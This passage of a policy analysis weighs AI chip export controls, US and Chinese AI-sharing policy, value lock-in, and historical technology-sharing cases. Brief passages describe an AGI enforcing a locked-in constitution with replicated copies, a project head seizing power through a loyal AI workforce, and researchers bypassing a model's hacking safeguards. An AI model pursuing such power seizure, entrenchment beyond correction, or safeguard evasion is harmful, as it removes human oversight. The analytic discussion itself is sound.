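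By then a scandal had made the status quo very hard to defend. News had broken of an alleged affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of being a Chinese spy. He resigned on 12 November. The Rhodium Group account also says that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials described "chaos" and a failure to act on evidence of smuggling.

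The government released the rule on renting compute three days after Huang's resignation, when Trump was about to leave for talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the scandal. Rhodium Group calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup" because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, as Commerce acknowledged in the first sentence of its press release. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their regulations, and Commerce may have been trying to disown this one.

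This is good evidence that policy depends on which officials are making it. The statute, the agency and the president were the same in October as in November. A change in which officials had more influence was enough to produce what Rhodium Group considers BIS's biggest technology control of Trump's second term. A week later, Commerce also blacklisted Megaspeed, after delaying for about a year.

Yet the officials who took over didn't design a new system. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule restored earlier licence requirements for China and several dozen other countries, which the Diffusion Rule had formally replaced. It kept worldwide control over chips made abroad with American technology, a technique officials had first developed for Huawei. The test of a company's ultimate parent and the measure of processing performance both came from the 2023 rules. Even Bessent's allies had to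 issue the rule through BIS, because export-control law gives Commerce the authority to write such rules.

The central idea wasn't new in November either. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported at the time, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* called the rule "long-awaited". An earlier Rhodium note, *Back to the Future*, described an administration pursuing containment and deal-making at once, with BIS drafting several containment measures. When a scandal creates sudden demand for action, officials are likely to use proposals that already exist, and in Washington most of those on chips and China are restrictive.

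Institutions seem to have influenced what the rule contained, while personalities and the scandal determined when it appeared. The direction of the change is weaker evidence that institutions mattered, because a scandal about chips leaking to China would push almost any government to tighten its controls, with or without years of practice. If strong institutions would have led to a rule like this 70% of the time and weak ones 55% of the time, the rule is only about 1.3 times as likely if institutions are strong as if they are weak.

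The balance among officials could shift again. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported on 29 November that Huang was already back as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump vouched for him. The same day, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls on high-end chips, but only if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced ones had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

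### What Congress is expected to do

Congress could make the controls harder for one official to loosen. Its leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. It was the first time he had signalled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

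The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, after giving allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

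The White House opposed all three bills as recently as August, Semafor reported, and in 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. That opposition matters less now because the Democrats won both houses in November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that a bill might attract enough votes to override a veto, and quoted a Republican on the Banking Committee who was already referring to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren". Warren supports all three bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described how she and other Senate Democrats pressed Trump in September over his dealings with Xi. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) concluded that the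 president might have to bargain.

The scandal added to this support, but much of it came earlier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. These votes suggest that the wish to keep chips from China is held by the country's political class more than by one president. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the struggle reflects a lasting difference of belief between the White House, which assumes it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, and Congress, which still considers denying China the technology feasible.

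Legislation would raise k, the chance that today's disposition lasts, at least as far as China is concerned. This would change an observer's forecast only slightly, because the core controls reveal little about the disposition that legislation would make more likely to last. With L = 1.2 for these controls and the other values from the original example, seeing the restrictions lowers the probability of sharing by 1.6 percentage points when k is 0.7 and by 2.0 points when k is 0.9.

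The law's direct effect could be larger. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the United States becomes the dominant power and, if it does, a 70% chance that the incentives of dominance leave its government a real choice. Suppose such a government has a 50% chance of wanting to share chips with China, and the law has a 50% chance of still being in force and, if it is, a 20% chance of stopping a willing government. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that the law lowers the probability of sharing by about 2.5 percentage points. The 20% is a guess based on Jackson-Vanik, which several presidents wanted to end for Russia but could mostly work around with waivers.

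The final text will affect how long the restrictions last. If the defence bill becomes law in December, an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales could end in mid-2028, before the next presidential election. Congress would then have to decide whether to renew it, and the Wolf Amendment shows how easily a temporary provision can become permanent when it is part of a bill that must pass every year. By 2028 Nvidia will have moved on to newer chips, so a ban on Blackwells may matter much less than whether Congress has updated the definition of restricted chips.

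## Whether dominance would change the incentives, and who would be dominant

A forecast based on today's policy could fail even if Congress wrote the chip controls into law and the officials who enforce them never changed their minds. This power shift problem arises because dominance would change what those officials stood to gain or lose. The United States now deals with countries that can retaliate, buy from someone else, or refuse to cooperate next time, and a dominant AI power might have little to fear from them.

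In the earlier formula, g was the chance that the incentives of dominance determine how a hegemon behaves, regardless of its disposition. Those incentives could favour more sharing or less.

### What a refusal at one price reveals about another

Suppose sharing AI with a rival would reduce a government's security by 10 units, and the government refuses. An observer can infer that it values sharing at less than 10 units, but not whether it values sharing at 9, 2 or nothing. If dominance later reduces that loss to 1 unit, a government that values sharing at 2 will start to share, even though its leaders and values haven't changed.

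How much the refusal lowers the chance of later sharing depends on how many governments would give up 1 to share but not 10. Suppose that, of 100 governments, 30 would give up more than 10 to share, 50 would give up between 1 and 10, and 20 would give up less than 1. If sharing means giving up 1, 80 would share. If it means giving up 10, 70 refuse, but 50 of those 70 would still share if they had to give up only 1. Learning that a government refused therefore lowers the probability that it would later share only from 80% to 71%.

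Suppose governments are more divided, with 35 above 10, only 5 between 1 and 10, and 60 below 1. A refusal then lowers the probability of later sharing from 40% to 8%. If a "sharer" means a government that would share at the later, lower cost, the likelihood ratio L is 1.6 in the first case and 8 in the second.

American policy looks more like the first case. People in Washington argue mostly about what chips would do for the Chinese military, which suggests many of them would take a different position if the chips helped it less. The H200 licences also suggest that at least some refusals depend on the terms.

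A government's refusal to share is much more informative when sharing is already cheap. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, although foreign aid took up only about 1% of the federal budget. The State Department kept some of the programmes, but the closure is still probably better evidence than any chip rule about whether this government would give away medicines that cost it very little.

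Dominance would probably make the benefits of AI easier to share, since a much richer country could supply medicines at little sacrifice and a secure one would worry less about helping a rival's economy. Sharing the capability itself would be riskier, because a country with enough chips and model weights might end the hegemon's dominance. The more the hegemon valued its position, the more it would stand to lose by supplying them. Terrorism could be a further reason not to share. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon expects AGI's most worrying effect on security to be that it helps small groups make weapons of mass destruction and undermine trust in government. A hegemon would still have that reason to keep its best models to itself even if no rival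 state were left.

The argument about prices also applies to coercion, but the result is less comforting. A state that leaves its neighbours alone when attacking them would bring heavy losses has shown only that it values domination less than avoiding those losses. If AI cut the losses by 90%, the state's past restraint would be a poor guide to its future behaviour.

### Why a dominant power might share less

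Some of today's AI sharing is a trade for things the United States needs. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, testified to the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that factories in Taiwan make most American-designed AI chips and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones. Washington therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Taiwan and the Netherlands. That reason would disappear if AI-run factories in Arizona could make both the chips and the machines.

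The table adds such returns to the earlier example. One government is nearly indifferent to foreigners and deals with a useful ally, while the other is more generous and deals with a rival.

| Case | Value of sharing for its own sake | Return from the other country | Cost of sharing | Net value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent government and ally, today | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 2.5 | Shares |
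| Indifferent government and ally, after dominance | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Withholds |
| Generous government and rival, today | 3 | 2 | 10 | −5 | Withholds |
| Generous government and rival, after dominance | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Shares |

Dominance reverses both governments' decisions even though their values stay the same, so an observer who predicted their later behavior from today's conduct would be wrong about both. Allies that get chips now because they are useful to the supplier therefore have less reason for confidence about the future than their present access suggests.

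Fear of punishment also restrains states. Patell and Guest note that governments deal with one another repeatedly, so a country that breaks its word can expect others to punish it later. A country with overwhelming AI power might not fear this. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained by it. They think a country that ruled the world as a tyrant would still lose the chance to lead it as an admired and prosperous example, but they don't expect that loss to be enough to restrain it on its own.

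Power might also change what leaders want. Officials who had spent years protecting a lead could come to value the lead itself, as Trump's remark about not opening up when you're leading suggests. Patell and Guest add that nobody in government has held power on this scale, so rivals may assume the worst. They cite the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely, which helps explain why rivals would be afraid but is weaker evidence of how a dominant power would behave.

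A government that became less generous would still share if it valued sharing at more than the new, lower cost. Suppose the cost of supplying medicines drops from 10 to 1. A government that once valued supplying them at 5 would start to supply them if its valuation fell to 2, but not if it fell to 0.5.

These incentives make a dominant power more likely to put itself first with chips and model weights than with medicines. The incentives for coercion are the most worrying, because dominance would remove the threat of retaliation that now deters it.

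### Rules that AI could preserve

Future presidents could reverse a dominant power's early choices, unless AI made reversal much harder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could let institutions preserve particular values or goals almost indefinitely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, summarises how a dominant power could preserve a constitution of its choice.

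1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that newer versions haven't drifted from the goal.

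Forethought compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution. The essay also describes two ways rulers themselves could get around the limit that death has always set on a dictator's time in power. AI might greatly extend human lives, or a ruler might train an AI to imitate them closely and put copies of it in every important post.

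Lock-in would matter a lot over long periods. If a disposition has an 80% chance of surviving each presidential election, as guessed earlier, it has about an 11% chance of surviving ten. If an AGI successfully enforced a constitution that locked the disposition in, it might survive all ten.

The rules and attitudes in place when a hegemon built such a system would therefore matter far more than earlier ones. Engineers writing an AGI's rules on foreign access might copy in the existing arms-embargo list, and Somalia could remain on it for centuries.

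A dominant country could preserve a promise by building its AI to keep it. Forethought suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. But the United States would have little reason to bind itself once it was dominant. It has more reason now, while other countries can still threaten it, so early work on a binding commitment would make the plan to lead first and share afterwards more believable.

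Lock-in is far from certain even if AGI arrives. Patell and Guest stress that developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse particular requests, and that a rule would be even harder to preserve as each generation of AI helped build the next. To preserve it, developers would probably also have to suppress their ability to change an AI's goals, which is one of the main protections against accidents. A government might reasonably decide that permanence wasn't worth the risk.

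### How dominant a state could become

Everything so far assumes that AI could make one actor too strong for others to constrain. In his chapter, Fearon doubts that AGI could make a state too strong for countries with well-protected nuclear weapons to constrain. The leading state would need either to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

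A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Missile defences wouldn't be enough either, because the enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on slow AI progress, because the obstacles he describes come from missing information and from the need for thousands of pieces of equipment to all work the first time.

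His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. It would once have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

If Fearon is right, China and Russia could still retaliate against a United States with much better AI. The power shift problem would then be smaller in America's dealings with them, and its present conduct would better predict its future conduct. But nuclear weapons protect a country from conquest much better than from exclusion. North Korea has deterred an invasion without getting Washington to lift its sanctions, and a threat of nuclear war over access to a cancer drug would be hard to believe. Brazil and Indonesia have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

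Patell and Guest also think it is unclear whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, by which they mean the ability to get one's way in every area of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. An advantage might be temporary, and a leader would then still have to consider how others would treat it once the advantage ended.

A country can also lead in AI in different ways. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's case for staying ahead of China, points out that the United States might have the best model for difficult mathematics while China used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Each country might then need something from the other. Bauschard also asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant. If no country controlled the AI, no country's export policy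 would help predict what it would do.

Partial dominance therefore seems more plausible than complete dominance. A leading state might be able to dictate terms to Brazil while remaining careful with China.

### The US executive

In the illustrative formula, the observed actor has a 70% chance of becoming dominant. Another actor could become dominant instead, and even "the United States" could mean the president's administration or an American company.

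Chip rules are fairly direct evidence about the executive, because the president's officials write and enforce them. The order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's models is closer to what a dominant AI power might do, because it concerned access to finished AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. It made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

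The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards against use in hacking. An American criminal could have used the same method, so a ban based on nationality is poorly matched to the danger. But export-control law mainly gives officials power over foreigners' access, and they may have used the power they had.

The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June with government approval, and users worldwide would regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other American and foreign partners. If 40 of 100 excluders and 30 of 100 sharers would have issued such an order, L is about 1.3.

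The president's powers over the use of force are better evidence about coercion than any export rule. Patell and Guest note that presidents have ordered limited military operations without first asking Congress, and that the Trump administration held that it needed no approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can report a covert action to only eight members of Congress.

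A president who accepted tighter limits on these powers would give outsiders some evidence of restraint, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. A strike by AI weapons lasting an afternoon could have fallen outside that definition.

### An AI company

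Government controls are weak evidence of a company's disposition, because the company must obey them whether or not it agrees with them. The rules it makes for itself are better evidence, especially where the law leaves it free to choose.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says the ban applies wherever the organisation operates, so it follows ownership, as the government's chip rules do. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* said no major US AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. Three months later, Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic was the only frontier company to have done so.

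The law did not require Anthropic's restriction. Some Chinese firms have got round the ban through foreign subsidiaries, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says their methods break Anthropic's terms but reportedly not US or Chinese law. Other American companies had the same choice and did not restrict such customers. The claim that almost anyone would impose the same restriction is therefore much weaker here than for the government's chip controls.

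Anthropic's ban is good evidence that a dominant Anthropic would withhold its models from Chinese-controlled organisations, but weak evidence of how it would treat other foreigners. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that their products could end up serving the military. It also worried that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with trusted American and allied companies, a partly commercial concern. None of these concerns applies to an independent hospital in Kenya.

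Chhabra's testimony bears more directly on the promise to share. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", both in AI and in the scientific, technological and manufacturing applications that AI could transform. Eleven months earlier, Amodei had written that the aim was not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. The two positions are compatible, since a country can lead in making medicines and still sell them to everyone. But people who want the largest possible lead in the applications have some reason to delay sharing them. Chhabra was testifying at a hearing about countering China, however, which gave him a reason to stress the lead.

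A company would have to escape its own government's control before it could become a dominant power. Anthropic objected publicly to the June order but complied at once. Patell and Guest expect that governments may buy the most powerful capabilities from companies or become more closely involved in running those companies. Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

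So a company would probably have to capture the state to become impossible to constrain. Fearon cites a report on how the head of an AI project could seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to that person. The relevant evidence would then be how a company limits its own leaders and whether it lets outsiders inspect its systems. Anthropic has promised government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. But it did so as the controls on its models ended and while it still needed official cooperation, so almost any company in its position might have done the same.

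### A coalition of states

The members of Amodei's proposed coalition could restrain one another, so dominance would change their incentives less than a single state's. The best evidence about such a coalition is how its likely members treat each other and what they require of newcomers.

The now-repealed AI Diffusion Rule capped chip sales to Poland, an American ally in NATO since 1999. If the United States would not sell unlimited chips to a country it has committed to defend, countries with no alliance could expect a long wait for full access.

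In another chapter of the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would adopt standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable. Kreps and colleagues explain that companies would have commercial reasons to join, including higher prices from governments and access to markets otherwise closed to them.

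A cartel must be able to shut others out, but this one might also make sharing easier. If its standards let sellers tell medical uses from military ones and the coalition still refused to let foreign hospitals buy chips, that would be much stronger evidence than today's controls that it wants to exclude others.

### China

US controls are almost no evidence of how a dominant China would behave, except as an example of how leading states behave in general. China's own rules are better evidence. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and took public comments until 15 November.

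The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

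Foreigners could still use Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would not apply to access through websites, apps or the interfaces that connect a model to other companies' software. The controls would also exempt technology already in the public domain, including through open-source releases. A Brazilian company could therefore pay to use a large Chinese model but might need Beijing's permission to receive the technology behind it.

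Washington favours a similar arrangement. Chhabra praised the Trump administration for promoting the American "AI stack" abroad, and wanted that to mean American models running on American chips in American data centres. Both governments would give foreigners AI services and keep much of the means of producing them. Their present policies suggest that whichever country became dominant would offer foreigners access that it could later withdraw.

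China's record of releasing open models may not mean that it would be more generous if it were dominant, because the price argument applies here too. A country that is behind can win customers by giving its models away, and it has less of a lead to lose. AsiaOne cites a July report that Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

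The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to rely on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaking out. Their explanation is more revealing because it implies that a country restricts exports more as it gets stronger.

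China already makes most of the world's solar panels, so its solar policy shows how it acts when it dominates an industry. It sells panels cheaply almost everywhere, but the October draft would add controls on 12 solar technologies, including some for making polysilicon, the panels' main raw material. If a dominant China treated AI the same way, other countries would get plenty of cheap AI services but little help in building their own.

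## What earlier technology leaders did after a period of exclusion

China's draft controls are too recent to show how long a technology leader keeps such restrictions, but older ones have already ended. In four well-known cases, Britain or the United States led in a technology, withheld it from foreigners, and later relented. These cases test whether a leader that excludes others early will also exclude them later.

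### Britain's artisans and machines

In the 18th century Britain made the world's best textile machinery, and Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home. It banned the export of stocking-making machines in the 1690s, and in 1718 it made recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers a crime. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later acts that extended the bans to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. By 1799 the bans also covered recruiting coal miners.

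By 1800, Britain had been tightening its restrictions for a century, and an observer would have predicted more exclusion. That prediction would have held until 1824, when Parliament repealed the laws against artisans emigrating. Earlier that year, a House of Commons committee had concluded that no law could stop determined artisans from leaving. It called the restrictions "unjust and impolitic" in its resolutions, which were printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The committee had also heard that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly thought the law would punish them for coming home.

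Britain took another 19 years to free machinery exports. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, saw no good reason to treat machines differently from mechanics, who were now free to leave the country. But cloth manufacturers were alarmed, and in May 1826, according to Hansard, he warned that allowing exports of every kind of machinery would cause "considerable mischief". The government instead licensed exports that it thought would not hurt British manufacturers, much as BIS now reviews H200 sales case by case.

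The licences covered only part of the production line. A foreign mill could buy British steam engines freely and, with a licence, the machines that prepared cotton for spinning. It could not legally buy many of the machines for the later stages, so it had a strong reason to smuggle them or have them made elsewhere. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records the Manchester MP Mark Philips describing the results in 1841. Smugglers charged an average premium of 25% to get a whole cotton mill's machinery out of the country. One exporter shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as "chaff cutters". Legal exports had also grown, from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840.

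William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal in August 1843. He estimated, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons*, that foreign-made machines cost 20% to 30% more than British ones. Transport and import duties would offset most of that difference, so repeal would save a foreign mill only 5% to 10% on its machines. Machines were a small part of the cost of cloth, so the saving on finished goods would be at most half a per cent. To keep foreign mills at that small disadvantage, Britain was giving up a growing trade. Belgium had exported an average of £146,000 of machinery a year over the previous five years, and British machine-makers expected orders of at least £300,000 if Parliament relaxed the law.

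Gladstone was arguing for a bill, so he had reason to make the ban look hopeless. An opponent replied that the government could enforce the ban by making manufacturers list every machine they built, an idea somewhat like the inventory checks in the Chip Security Act. But Jeremy's research in the Board of Trade's records supports Gladstone's main point. Jeremy found that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

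Britain repealed its ban on machinery exports in 1843, but it was still willing to force open foreign markets with warships. A year earlier, it had ended the First Opium War by making China cede Hong Kong and open five ports to trade.

### Nuclear cooperation with Britain

A century later Britain was the country asking for access. But in 1940 a British mission to Washington had disclosed secret work on radar and atomic energy without demanding anything in return (Turchetti 2020, *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*). In June 1942 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to share their atomic research without restriction. Nobody wrote the agreement down, so American officials could be ignorant of it, or pretend to be (International Churchill Society 2013).

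James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leading administrator of the bomb project, wanted to stop sharing most of the work with Britain. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes his December 1942 letter to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. Conant thought the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to help win the war they were both fighting. Britain wasn't producing plutonium, so telling it how to would not help. He expected that sharing less would improve secrecy, and he didn't think it would be unfair to the British. A January 1943 memorandum set rules based on this reasoning. Churchill complained the next month in a telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, that the Americans wanted to hear about British experiments while "refusing altogether any information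 about theirs".

Churchill then won several promises from Roosevelt. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other and set terms for exchanging information. In September 1944 they agreed in a signed note that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it.

The promises had little support among American officials. Bush learned of the 1944 note only after Roosevelt had signed it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was "much disturbed" that the president had negotiated without his advisers. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, later had to ask the British for a copy of the note, which Churchill supplied in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

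Roosevelt died in April 1945. That November, Harry Truman signed another statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". But when Britain asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. Congress settled the matter in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act. According to a history by Brown, the original bill had offered some exchange of scientific information, but the final act allowed people to be executed for passing on restricted civilian or military data.

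An observer in 1945 could have forecast 1946 better from Conant's restriction than from the promises, but this was somewhat accidental. Turchetti describes how, by September 1944, Bush and Conant were recommending free international exchange of scientific information to make the world safer, so the restriction was not evidence that Conant had a lasting wish to exclude others. It matched what happened because Congress, which had not been party to the secret promises, also wanted to protect an American secret.

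The terms of the promises made much of this foreseeable. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, quotes the Quebec agreement, which promised full exchange on research but left information about large plants to "ad hoc arrangements". Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, used that phrase to withhold what he wanted. Truman's distinction between basic science and plant construction was similar to the one made at Quebec. The agreement also let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain would get after the war.

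American negotiators also told the British that they were refusing because nothing should endanger the United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy. This matters for any plan to lead first and share afterwards, because the prospect of a general settlement later became a reason not to help an ally now, and the settlement never came. The United States reopened talks with Britain in 1947 because it wanted uranium. Under an interim arrangement, Britain was receiving half of all newly available ore and had more than it could use. The resulting agreement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore and gave Britain limited information exchange in nine areas.

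Britain built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a successful thermonuclear design in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In July 1958 the United States resumed sharing weapons information with Britain, under an amended law that allowed it to share bomb designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. The United States shared civilian nuclear technology sooner, helping other countries with research reactors under Atoms for Peace from the mid-1950s, when it still withheld bomb designs from Britain.

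The United States and Britain kept their Quebec promise not to use the bomb against each other throughout this period. Anyone who took the 1946 cut-off as evidence that the United States would threaten to attack Britain would have been badly wrong.

### GPS

The United States promised civilians access to GPS before it restricted that access. The US military began building the satellite navigation system in the 1970s. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Two weeks later, Ronald Reagan's administration announced that civilian aircraft everywhere could use GPS free of charge once it was ready.

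Early tests showed that the civilian signal was more accurate than the Pentagon had expected, and an enemy could use it to guide weapons, so from March 1990 the military deliberately degraded it. A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The military added small, changing errors to the satellites' timing. Its own receivers could remove the errors with a secret key, but civilian users could be off by about 100 metres. In 1990, an observer who trusted the rule would have expected the best signal to stay military, while one who trusted Reagan's offer would have expected access. The second observer would technically have been right, since Reagan had never promised the best accuracy.

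The US policy of degrading the civilian GPS signal was awkward from the start. The army didn't have enough military receivers for the 1991 war with Iraq, so soldiers used civilian ones, and the Pentagon turned off the deliberate errors until the fighting was over. Civilian engineers also found a way to correct the errors. A ground station that knows its exact position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. By the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting such corrections at government expense while the Pentagon was still adding the errors.

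In March 1996 Bill Clinton's administration said it intended to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years. Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, which made civilian GPS about ten times as accurate overnight. He said the military could now deny the signal in a particular region if it had to, and so no longer needed to degrade it everywhere. In 2007 the Pentagon decided that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the ability to degrade the civilian signal.

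Unlike current chip rules, the 1996 policy stated when the restriction would end. This gave outsiders a date by which to judge the promise, and the government kept its word six years early. The promise was easier to keep because the government had a ready substitute for what it was giving up.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition because foreigners could use it to hide from American intelligence. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. The American standard since 1977 had been 56 bits, which allows about 65,000 times as many possible keys, because each extra bit doubles the number.

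Daily Maverick (2025) describes how Netscape, Lotus and Microsoft had to sell weakened "international versions" of their software while European and Israeli firms developed strong encryption and volunteers published code that anyone could download. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computer time to break a message from Netscape's export version in eight days. A customer in Germany therefore had good reason to buy from another supplier.

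In 1993 an observer had good reason to expect the United States to keep restricting encryption exports. The government was investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad over the internet, and was promoting a chip that would let officials decrypt Americans' calls. But it dropped the investigation in January 1996 and moved commercial encryption off the munitions list that November. At first it let companies export 56-bit products on the condition that they commit to building in a way to recover the keys. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. Seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained excluded.

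*Daily Maverick* gives some of the credit to courts that ruled that source code was protected speech. Those rulings added pressure, but an appeals court had withdrawn the most important one for rehearing, and the government issued the new rules without waiting for a final defeat. By then the ban was costing American companies sales and doing little to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it.

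### What made the leaders relent

In the table, the period for encryption begins in 1977, when the United States published its first public encryption standard. The period for nuclear weapons begins with Conant's restriction, though Roosevelt's promises interrupted that restriction.

| Case | Early policy | What the rule predicts | What happened | Time to reversal | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
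| British artisans | Ban on recruiting them for work abroad, 1718 | Continued ban | Repeal in 1824 | 106 years | The ban was unenforceable |
| British machines | Export bans from the 1690s | Continued ban | Licences after 1825, repeal in 1843 | Nearly 150 years | Foreign machine-makers, smuggling, exporters' lobbying |
| Nuclear weapons information | Limits on Britain, January 1943 | Exclusion after the war | Cut-off in 1946, sharing in 1958 | 15 years, or 12 from the cut-off | Britain's own bombs and Soviet progress |
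| GPS | Civilian signal degraded, March 1990 | Continued degrading | Full civilian accuracy in May 2000 | 10 years | Civilian workarounds and demand, a military substitute |
| Strong encryption | Export treated as arms sales | Continued controls | Loosened for most buyers, 1996 to 2000 | About 23 years | Foreign products, exporters' lobbying, court cases |

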